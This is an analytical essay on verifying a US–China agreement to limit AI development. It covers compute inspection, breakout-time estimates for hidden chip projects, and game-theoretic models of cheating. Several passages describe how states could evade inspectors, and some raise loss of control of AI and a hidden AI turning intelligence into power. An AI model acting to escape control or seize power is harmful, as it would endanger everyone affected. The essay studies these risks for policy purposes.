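R1 is weaker evidence against an agreement than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum allowed in their draft agreement. Sixteen H100s would have needed about eight years to do that much computation. American officials misjudged how good the model would be, but inspectors checking compute would have had a good chance of noticing the training run. This protection will weaken as algorithms improve, which is a reason for an agreement to lower its limits over time.

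Arnold describes two possible intelligence failures. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. AI can also advance in spurts, faster than agencies can collect and interpret intelligence. Development is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and a government may use false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

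An agreement would help with the first mistake, since American inspectors could visit the new data centres and see what they were for. It would help much less with the second, because inspectors cannot examine a discovery that its inventors have kept secret.

Theft is another gap. A government could obey every limit on training and still get a more capable model by stealing the weights, which are a large file. Tight control of the cables can help, because a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 25 years to send over a hidden channel that carried 10 kilobits a second. But a written description of a new training method might fill only 100 kilobytes, which the same channel would carry in 80 seconds.

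Capability can also grow without new training. Reasoning models give better answers when they spend more computation on a problem, so a model can become more useful when its owner gives it more chips. A limit on training would not cover this, so inspectors would also have to monitor inference, which would bring them closer to customers' conversations and to military work.

### What inspection gives away

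Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a problem Daley expects to be worse for AI.

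The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each state needs to see enough of the other's activities to know that it is complying, but that much access may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of access is both enough to reassure one side and safe for the other, so the states reach no agreement even if both would like one.

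The trade-off is easiest for weapons that are visible from outside and have no other use. Satellites can count missile silos without anyone entering the site. Biological weapons are at the other extreme. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and an inspector has to go into the factory to find out which. A data centre falls between the two because it is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may be serving customers, analysing intelligence and training a new model.

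To confirm that an American training run stayed below an agreed limit, Chinese inspectors might ask how many chips the data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data moves between them and what the training code does. Daley points out that the inspectors could also learn from the answers how quickly the United States can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Most of this information would be useful to someone planning an attack.

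The MIRI draft would make such an attack easier because it requires each country to gather its chips into relatively few places and register where they are. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the chips would be easier to disable if a country cheated, and that threat may deter cheating. But the register would also serve as a list of targets in a war unrelated to any breach, such as one over Taiwan.

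Daley thinks better monitoring could leave less room for agreement. AI can help inspectors get more out of limited data, but it can also help them work out secrets from the same data. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it ask for more access. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from today's records using AI five years from now.

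### Could monitoring reveal only compliance?

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out a version of the plan with network taps and sealed computers that addresses at least part of this problem. Inspectors never see the training code or data. The sealed computer gives them only a result in a format both sides have agreed on beforehand, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might eventually replace the sealed computer.

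Daley wants any agreement to have filterability, his term for the inspected country's ability to check for itself what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Even a long series of yes-or-no answers would reveal when a laboratory ran its large experiments. An intelligence agency could combine those dates with satellite images, electricity use and news of who was hiring.

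The design can keep a training method secret, but inspectors still have to know where the data centre is and how many chips it holds. This gives away little about a large commercial site, which satellites can already see, but inspecting a secret military data centre reveals that it exists. Governments will want to exempt such sites, but an exempt site would be a very good place to run a covert project.

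Engineers won't be able to remove all doubt about whether a country is cheating, so politicians will have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and the two sides disagreed about how difficult. Opponents of an AI agreement will likewise be able to describe some way of cheating that inspectors could miss.

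Daley suggests testing the methods before negotiations begin, so that both governments start from the same evidence about what inspectors can detect and what inspections give away. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the detection of nuclear tests, and negotiators later built its work into the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of testing that laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies could begin without waiting for a treaty.

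## How long a breakout would take

The faster a cheater could do something dangerous with hidden chips, the less doubt about them a government can accept. Inspectors and spies have many chances to expose a project that takes 15 years, but one that takes six months might finish before anyone finds it.

Breakout time is roughly the amount of research left to do, divided by the violator's speed. The permitted level of AI determines how much is left, and any discoveries that the violator can steal or read in a published paper reduce it. Speed depends on compute and on how much the violator's existing AI helps its researchers. Leaving that help aside for now, a simple formula is

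breakout time = W / cᵃ

where W is the remaining work, in years at the pace of an all-out race, and c is the violator's compute as a fraction of what the racers would use. The exponent a measures how strongly speed depends on compute. If a is 1, a quarter of the compute gives a quarter of the speed. If a is 0.5, speed grows with the square root of compute, and a quarter of the compute gives half the speed.

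### The hidden project in Plan A

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China signs the deal but runs a secret project from the start. A reader asked why that project would need more than ten years for work that a racing world would finish in about one. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half for AI research.

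The hidden project's 500,000 chips are 1/200 of 100 million research chips. The square root of 200 is about 14, so with a = 0.5 the project moves at about 1/14 of the racing pace and takes 14 years to do one year's work. If it starts in early 2030, it finishes in 2044, about when the reader understood it to succeed in the scenario. The team used a more detailed model, so the match is partly luck, but the calculation explains why Astral Codex Ten could report an estimate of more than a decade to a decisive advantage.

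A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If inspectors and spies had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years but only a 23% chance for 14. The team gives the project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough, according to a passage a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

Part of this confidence depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The team expects lie detectors and better monitoring, both developed with AI, to rule out a hidden project by 2040. But one member put the chance of reliable lie detectors in such a scenario at only about two in three. Without them, the team thinks inspectors would still very probably find a project of this size, but it is less sure.

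### What the missing 1.5% is a share of

The AI Futures Project expects a search to miss 1.5% of chips. Astral Codex Ten applies that percentage to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If it applies to all 200 million chips in the world, the search would miss 3 million, six times the hidden project's 500,000. If it applies only to China's chips, and the 500,000 are the ones missed, China would have about 33 million chips, a sixth of the world's total.

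The team's study of covert projects, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's July post *Plan A*, suggests another explanation. According to the study, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Of 200 million chips, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 1.5% figure therefore looks like a rounded worst case for the whole world, and the 500,000 chips, or 0.25%, look like one case within the range.

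It is a fairly favourable case for the inspectors. The same reader gave the study's median as 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. With a = 0.5 and the same 100 million research chips, 1.5 million hidden chips would need about eight years for one year's work, and 3 million would need just under six. (The world's stock would be larger by the time the deal took effect, so the real shares would be somewhat smaller.)

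Smuggling gives some idea of how hard it would be for inspectors to miss only 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute and is more than the hidden project has in the scenario. Many of the smuggled chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that China would have to declare, but inspectors couldn't use sales records to find the chips.

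### How much a shortage of chips slows research

The square root is only one guess. It fits Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that ten times more compute would make research about three times faster. But in its July post, the AI Futures Project guessed that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Six times slower corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78. Both estimates could be right if cutting compute by some factor slows research more than raising it by the same factor speeds research up.

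With an exponent of 0.78, a project with 1/200 of the compute would be 62 times slower than the racers. Across the team's range of exponents, it would be 18 to 120 times slower.

However, comparing one project with all the world's AI research may be misleading, because competing laboratories duplicate much of each other's work. The team has also said that the hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that figure refers to each laboratory separately, the project looks less hopeless. The table shows how long the project would need to do one year's work.

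| Hidden project's compute | a = 0.5 | a = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/200 (compared with all research chips) | 14 years | 62 years |
| 1/30 (compared with one leading laboratory) | 5.5 years | 14 years |

Three of the four results support the claim of more than a decade. The fourth would be a problem for Plan A, which depends on the deal lasting until 2040.

All four also assume that the deal begins when a racing world would be one year from superintelligence. If governments waited until it was three months away, the 14-year breakout would shrink to three and a half years, and the 5.5-year breakout to less than a year and a half. The team thinks hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding.

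Worn-out chips could slow a hidden project considerably. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought that most AI chips break after about five years. Suppose half of the project's chips fail every five years and it can't replace them. With a = 0.5, its speed halves every ten years. A project that would otherwise take 14 years would then take more than 50, and one that would otherwise take 5.5 years would take about seven.

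### Leaked discoveries and stolen models

A hidden project could use the research that Plan A would require companies to publish. The team would therefore have regulators hold back new algorithms and improve legal AI mainly by adding chips, because 100 million chips can't leak to a hidden project the way an algorithm can.

Legal laboratories might still discover new methods at 1/20 of the racing pace, while the hidden project adds its own work at 1/14 of that pace. Each year the project would then complete 1/20 + 1/14, or about 12%, of the work that remained at the start, so it would finish in about eight years instead of 14. If the legal laboratories worked at 1/10 of the racing pace, it would finish in just under six. These estimates assume that the hidden project never repeats what the others have published, so the real gain would be smaller.

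Published discoveries matter even more to a hidden project if research depends heavily on compute. With an exponent of 0.78 on compute, the project would need 62 years alone. It would need less than nine if others kept publishing discoveries at a tenth of the pace of a race, and most of its progress would then come from their papers.

The length of a breakout therefore depends heavily on whether governments can slow legal research. Publishing research should discourage companies from looking for new algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. But Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

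A critic of the plan doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. If legal research continued at half the pace of a race, it would finish the remaining year's work in two years, and the hidden project would be a minor worry.

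The cheater might also steal the finished models. A hidden project that used a stolen model to triple its research speed would need less than five years instead of 14. In the scenario, the two governments quickly become confident they can prevent such theft, and resume development in January 2030. The team says the date could slip, but the plan depends on the governments eventually agreeing whether theft is possible. The team also wants better ways to limit what a cheater could gain by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers.

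### Could a hidden project need far fewer chips?

An unforeseen AI design could make the comparison of chip counts almost irrelevant. One reader pointed out that a human brain may do the equivalent of about one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations, per second, which is roughly what an H100 can do. If this very uncertain figure for the brain is right, the hidden project would have enough hardware to run the equivalent of half a million brains and would lack only the knowledge of how to build a brainlike AI.

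The team replied that sudden improvements that need far less compute than the leading models have been rare. People have long tried to design brainlike AI without success, and the team sees no reason the deal would make a discovery more likely. This is reasonable evidence against a breakthrough in any given year, but weaker evidence against one over a decade in which millions of AI systems as good as human experts do research.

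A smaller breakthrough could also matter. Another sevenfold jump in efficiency, like the one the transformer brought, would let 500,000 chips do the work of 3.5 million. With a = 0.5, that would cut the time needed from 14 years to a little over five.

Another objection comes from a reader of the team's blog, who expects analogue hardware to become between a million and ten billion times more efficient than today's chips and to start gaining ground in 2030–35. Such hardware would use physical processes to do calculations directly. The forecast is a very optimistic reading of laboratory results, and the new devices would still need factories. But an agreement that tracked only today's types of chip would miss them.

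Ordinary progress is harder to dismiss. If computing needs keep falling to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in just under five years 500,000 chips will do the work that 100 million did at the start. Halving the rate of progress would extend this to nearly ten years. This progress comes largely from the same discoveries that leak through published papers, measured here in chips instead of years, so the two effects shouldn't be added together.

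Scott Alexander accepts on Astral Codex Ten that any such deal has a time limit. Once a university-sized computer could train dangerous AI, each country could hide a few, and neither could trust the other's declarations. He expects it to take decades to reach that point, because the agreement would slow the research that makes AI cheaper to train.

### A cheat that pays by slowing the rival

The team argues that a covert project with less than a 10% chance of success would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China's real aim could be to slow the United States. If China signed the deal and ran a secret project, it would slow American progress even if the project failed, so the reader thought this scenario much more likely than 10%.

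The 10% is the chance that a covert project would work, though, not the chance that China would try one. The objection also credits the project with slowing the United States, but China would get the same slowdown by signing the agreement and complying, without the risk of getting caught.

A low chance of success isn't enough to deter cheating. If the only penalty were a return to the earlier race, China might think it had little to lose from a secret project, especially if the deal had already held America back for several years. China could also value the project as insurance against American cheating.

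### Open breakout

The team considers the collapse of the deal a much bigger risk than a successful covert project. It gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or being badly weakened before 2040. After a collapse, a country could openly use all its chips.

Suppose the United States controls five-sixths of the world's 200 million chips and China one-sixth, and each turns all of its chips over to research. The United States then has about 167 million research chips, compared with the 100 million the whole world was using for research during the race. With a = 0.5, it would complete a year of the racing world's research in about nine months. China, with 33 million chips, would need about 21 months.

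Both times would shrink if the number of chips kept growing during the deal. Kokotajlo warned in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that countries that resumed the race might have ten or even 100 times as much compute as before. With ten times as much, the United States would need three months and China less than seven. If the two countries had also raised the permitted level until only three months' work was left, these times would fall to about three weeks and seven weeks. These estimates leave out the time needed to reorganise data centres and plan experiments, which would matter a lot if the rest of the work took only three weeks.

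The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". While the deal holds, it helps to run the economy and makes any hidden project look tiny by comparison. If the deal breaks down, governments can quickly redirect it to the research they had agreed not to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the danger can grow even if neither country's AI improves, because the visible gap between them is a poor guide to how fast either could move.

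Plan A would also let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. That would remove any head start one side might have had when the race resumed, but one reader worried that it would increase the number of companies that might build superintelligence from a few to dozens. The team's main remedy for the extra compute is to destroy the chips built after the deal began.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

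Shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, a proposal appeared online for an AI pause modelled on the Iran deal. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled team with plenty of resources would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level.

A limit based on breakout time may have to cover AI that is not itself dangerous. If better AI speeds up research, going from 80% to 100% of the way to the dangerous level takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might therefore be harmless to use and still leave too little time to stop someone from going further.

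The target of two to three years includes a large margin for error. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least one year, because governments and international bodies are slow. If the estimate is off, aiming for three years could still leave one year, while aiming for one might leave only four months.

This target isn't comparable with Plan A's estimate of more than a decade, which is for a small hidden project to reach a decisive advantage. The September proposal assumes a well-resourced team, and it counts AI as dangerous once it can fully automate AI research or help someone carry out a biological attack. AI could reach either threshold well before superintelligence.

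The author thought in September that fully automated AI research was only one to two years away. If so, a freeze at the current level would already miss the target, and the two countries would have to lower the permitted level, reduce the number of chips or delete the strongest models. They could partly trade these measures against each other. In the author's example, a pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allowed Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

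A lower ceiling would deny people whatever the banned models could have done for them, including in medicine and science. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did, so most of the economic benefit might survive. The greater loss for his plan would be the expert-level AI systems he wants to use for safety work. The burden would also fall mainly on the United States, because a ceiling well below the best American models might require China to give up very little.

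*Chip caps.* Raising breakout time from one year to three would require cutting the number of chips to a ninth if a = 0.5, or to about a quarter if a = 0.78. Either cut would take away many of the chips that serve ordinary customers. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder domestic rule that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research. But a government that openly left an agreement could switch the customers' chips to research, so a cap meant to slow an open breakout has to cover all the chips.

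The cap would also have to tighten over time. If computing needs kept falling threefold each year, the cap would have to fall just as fast to keep the breakout time constant.

A cap low enough to prevent a quick breakout makes hidden chips more valuable. One critic of Plan A would destroy much of the existing stock of chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. He guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading AI again would then take ten to 20 years. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips, which would hardly matter under Plan A, might give their owner a real advantage after such destruction. By 2040 a secret project might be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else had almost no chips.

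The critic thought spies would probably find the project first. He added that its AI would have fewer ways to turn intelligence into power, because there would be no huge data centres or large robot economy to take over. I think his side of the argument is stronger if the hidden AI needs factories to become dangerous, but weaker if cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough.

*Deleting model weights.* The September proposal calls for deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, on the grounds that GPT-6 will greatly speed up AI research even though it can't automate that research. The developers would lose products they had spent heavily on, and their customers would have to return to weaker models. Chinese companies would lose the chance to train their own models on the deleted models' answers.

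Deletion can push the starting point back only as far as the best open-weights models, which anyone can download and keep. The author puts these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Adding that to his one to two years gives a breakout time of one and a half to just over two and a half years, so deletion alone might not reach even the lower end of his target.

Deleting the models would probably not delay a breakout for long, because the developers would still know how they had built them. One million H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could repeat the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two weeks. A model that took ten times as much computation would need about five months on the same chips, or two weeks on ten times as many. Governments could make retraining harder by also destroying the training code and data, but thousands of researchers would still remember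 their methods.

Deletion is also almost impossible to verify. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company erase its servers and later check that no declared data centre was running the model, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. When Iran reduced its stock of enriched uranium, inspectors could weigh what was left, and Iran could not have kept a copy of what it gave up.

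A secret copy would be of little use while the agreement held, except to a hidden project with enough chips to run it. But if the government broke out openly, it could load the copy onto its data centres the same day. Each side would therefore have to plan for how quickly the other could break out if it had kept everything.

Under the September proposal, the limits would change as circumstances do. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the strongest permitted model deleted and fall back to the one before it. If someone released an open-weights model above the permitted level, nobody could recall it, so the authority could lower the cap on chips instead.

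Both governments would have to accept an estimate of how much time they had lost. Experts could calculate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium, but estimates for AI are less certain. Plan A leaves open whether a project with 1/200 of the compute would be 18 or 120 times slower. China and the United States could therefore agree on a breakout time of two years and still disagree widely about how many chips that allowed.

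## When keeping the agreement is each side's best choice

A government that could break out of an AI agreement in two years might still decide not to, depending on what it would gain, how likely it is to get caught and what it thinks the other government is doing. Researchers study such decisions with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but they disagree about which game the AI race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would cheat on any agreement they couldn't enforce, while in a trust dilemma each would keep the agreement as long as it expected the other to.

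### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes when the AI race has this form. In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Each chooses to develop it carefully or fast. Going fast improves a country's chance of being first, but if either goes fast, both face the extra danger.

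Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. A careful country with a fast rival has a one-in-four chance of being first, and the shared harm from the danger is 1. These numbers are invented. The table shows each country's expected payoff, with the American one first.

| | China is careful | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US goes fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

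If China is careful, the United States gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If China goes fast, the United States gets 5 by going fast too and only 3 by being careful. China faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 5, although both could have had 6. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

Now raise the shared cost to 3. Going fast alone increases a country's chance of winning by a quarter, which is worth a quarter of the 8-point gap between the two prizes, or 2. That no longer covers the cost. Against a careful rival, a country now gets 6 by being careful and 5 by going fast, so neither wants to change if both are careful. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

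(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A and B are the prizes for coming first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a fast one, and c is the shared cost.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, but argues that this makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to end up defenceless might start a war first. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would make losing control more likely. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower every other institution in their own country.

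If racing is that dangerous, a country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but a country needs very little trust to hold back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

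The one-in-nine figure depends on the paper's assumption that a country racing alone would get a payoff of only 2. If the payoff were 9, the required trust would rise to 50%, and if it were 9.9, to about 91%. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The case for a deal that needs little verification therefore depends on the claim that racing alone would turn out badly for the winner.

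### How dangerous racing would have to be

A post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts a number on how badly it would have to turn out. Suppose a country races alone. With probability q it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster of size D, and otherwise it wins a prize of size W. If nobody builds superintelligence, the payoff is zero. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint if

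q > W / (W + D).

If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control has to exceed 50% for keeping the agreement to be each side's best choice. The threshold drops to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of losing gives a country a strong reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but no reason if it knows its rival is holding back. So if a Chinese victory would be intolerable, the United States needs good inspectors, but it doesn't follow that the United States would cheat if China complied.

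Some people who run AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the risk at 10% or more. A government may estimate the risk differently or value winning more highly. One optimistic government is enough to break the deal. If China thinks the chance of losing control is 20%, the United States thinks it is 2%, and both consider losing control nine times as bad as winning is good, China would keep the agreement as long as the United States did, but the United States would want to cheat.

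In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace argues more generally that going fast isn't clearly good for a country, even selfishly, and that people think it is because they see companies racing. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

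### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan has made the most pessimistic argument about these beliefs. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why even a very large danger might not make governments cautious.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first AGI will be safe. If it is safe, the country that deploys it wins a prize worth 50 and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe follows and each country loses 100. Deploying lowers a country's payoff by 1. The first country to deploy can therefore expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and the second can expect −50. Both countries expect a loss, but the first expects a smaller one. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison, because each country loses the same amount whoever causes it.

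In this example, a country prefers to go first if the prize is worth at least 2, but deployment is a good idea only if the prize is worth at least 102. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where countries deploy an AI that they expect to make them worse off. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the upper limit would rise to 1,002 and the lower one would stay at 2. In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument that places Washington and Beijing in this region already. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies also race if the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

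The danger of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a government thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it expects going first to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 40%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, this adds 10 to the value of going first, and a larger loss would add more.

However, the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. If we add it, and assume that each country has an even chance of going first in a race, a country's payoff is 0 if neither deploys, −26 if it deploys alone, −38 if both race and −50 if only the other deploys. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to deploy if it expects the other to deploy. The suicide region covers only what happens after trust has failed, so it doesn't show that trust has to fail.

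Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each country has to assume that the other is speeding up. That is a fair description of 2026, but an agreement would be meant to change that assumption. Tan accepts that verification could do this for a while. If inspectors can show that a rival is far from being able to deploy AGI, a government has time to consider the danger. But as the rival gets close to deployment, a country that sees itself losing may rush out an unsafe system.

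Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a version of their model with repeated rounds. In the first table, going fast against a careful rival is worth 1 more than being careful. If careful development is also worth 0.2 more than going fast in every round in which AGI doesn't arrive, for instance because it costs less, a country does better by being careful until the chance of AGI arriving in a given round exceeds one in six.

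Tan proposes preventing the final sprint by having the winner share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of it. This would remove the incentive to race, but a country that fears its rival gaining a decisive advantage has little reason to believe that the winner would hand over nearly half of the gains, since nobody could force it to.

### The price of catching cheats

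Even in a prisoner's dilemma, governments can keep an agreement if cheating is likely enough to be caught. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how likely detection has to be and what the two countries would pay for it. In the game, a leader and a follower have agreed to pause developing more capable AI while continuing safety research, but either can secretly break the pause. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

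| | Follower pauses | Follower secretly advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader secretly advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country's payoff is 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances. Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

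Small changes to these beliefs would change the game. Gan's calculation is for governments that see a 20% chance of catastrophe if they advance alone. If they put the chance at 35%, the payoff from advancing alone would fall to 2.45, below the 2.5 each side gets when both comply. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to cheat on a partner that complies.

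Before the pause, the countries agree on how much monitoring to pay for. The level of monitoring is m, the average rate at which it would expose a cheater, in findings per month. If monitoring exposes the cheater within the response window of w months, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. If monitoring doesn't expose the cheater in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

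The chance of escaping detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Gan calls the 0.383 the breakout temptation. The 2.2 is a side's gain over a race if it cheats successfully, and the 1.5 is its gain if it keeps the agreement. With a response window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, monitoring would take an average of 31 months to expose a cheat and would have only a 32% chance of doing so within the window. This is enough because, compared with cooperating, a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

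Monitoring also can't leave either country worse off than it would be in a race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is otherwise worth 1.5 more than a race, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w, where w is the response window in months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If it is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than a race.

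### Why time runs out

The response window gets shorter during a pause. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes that long because the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and as it draws closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

The supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, though. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much compute as at the start and can do its own research four times as fast. It can't copy any faster, so the time it needs to catch up falls by only about half.

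| Months into the pause | Time to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, racing (worth 1.0) would be better for the countries than paying for enough monitoring, even though neither country's AI has improved.

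These times are much shorter than the decade or more that a hidden project might need under Plan A, because Gan's follower only has to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. The hidden project would have to do original research until it had a decisive advantage.

Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last much longer, until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned three-year pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, no deal would be possible, because the countries would need a window of 13.79 months and would have only 12 even on the first day.

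The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, or if compute doubled every three months instead of six. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would last longer because compute would grow more slowly.

The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by about a third. When the payoffs include the same reduction in risk, cooperation becomes more attractive and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. That is still less than half of the five years Plan A's pause would take.

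The later months of a pause are valuable. Gan's simulation, which uses a more dangerous scenario than the one behind the payoffs, gives an 80% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. A one-year mutual pause lowers this to 27%, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

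### How much the dates mean

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the figure of 18.9 months depends on payoffs that Gan chose as an illustration. The least certain of these is the cost of monitoring, which is 0.86 on the first day, more than half of the agreement's value to each country. The equipment would probably cost far less than that, judging by the estimates for Plan A. But Gan leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If governments take that risk into account, 0.86 may be too low.

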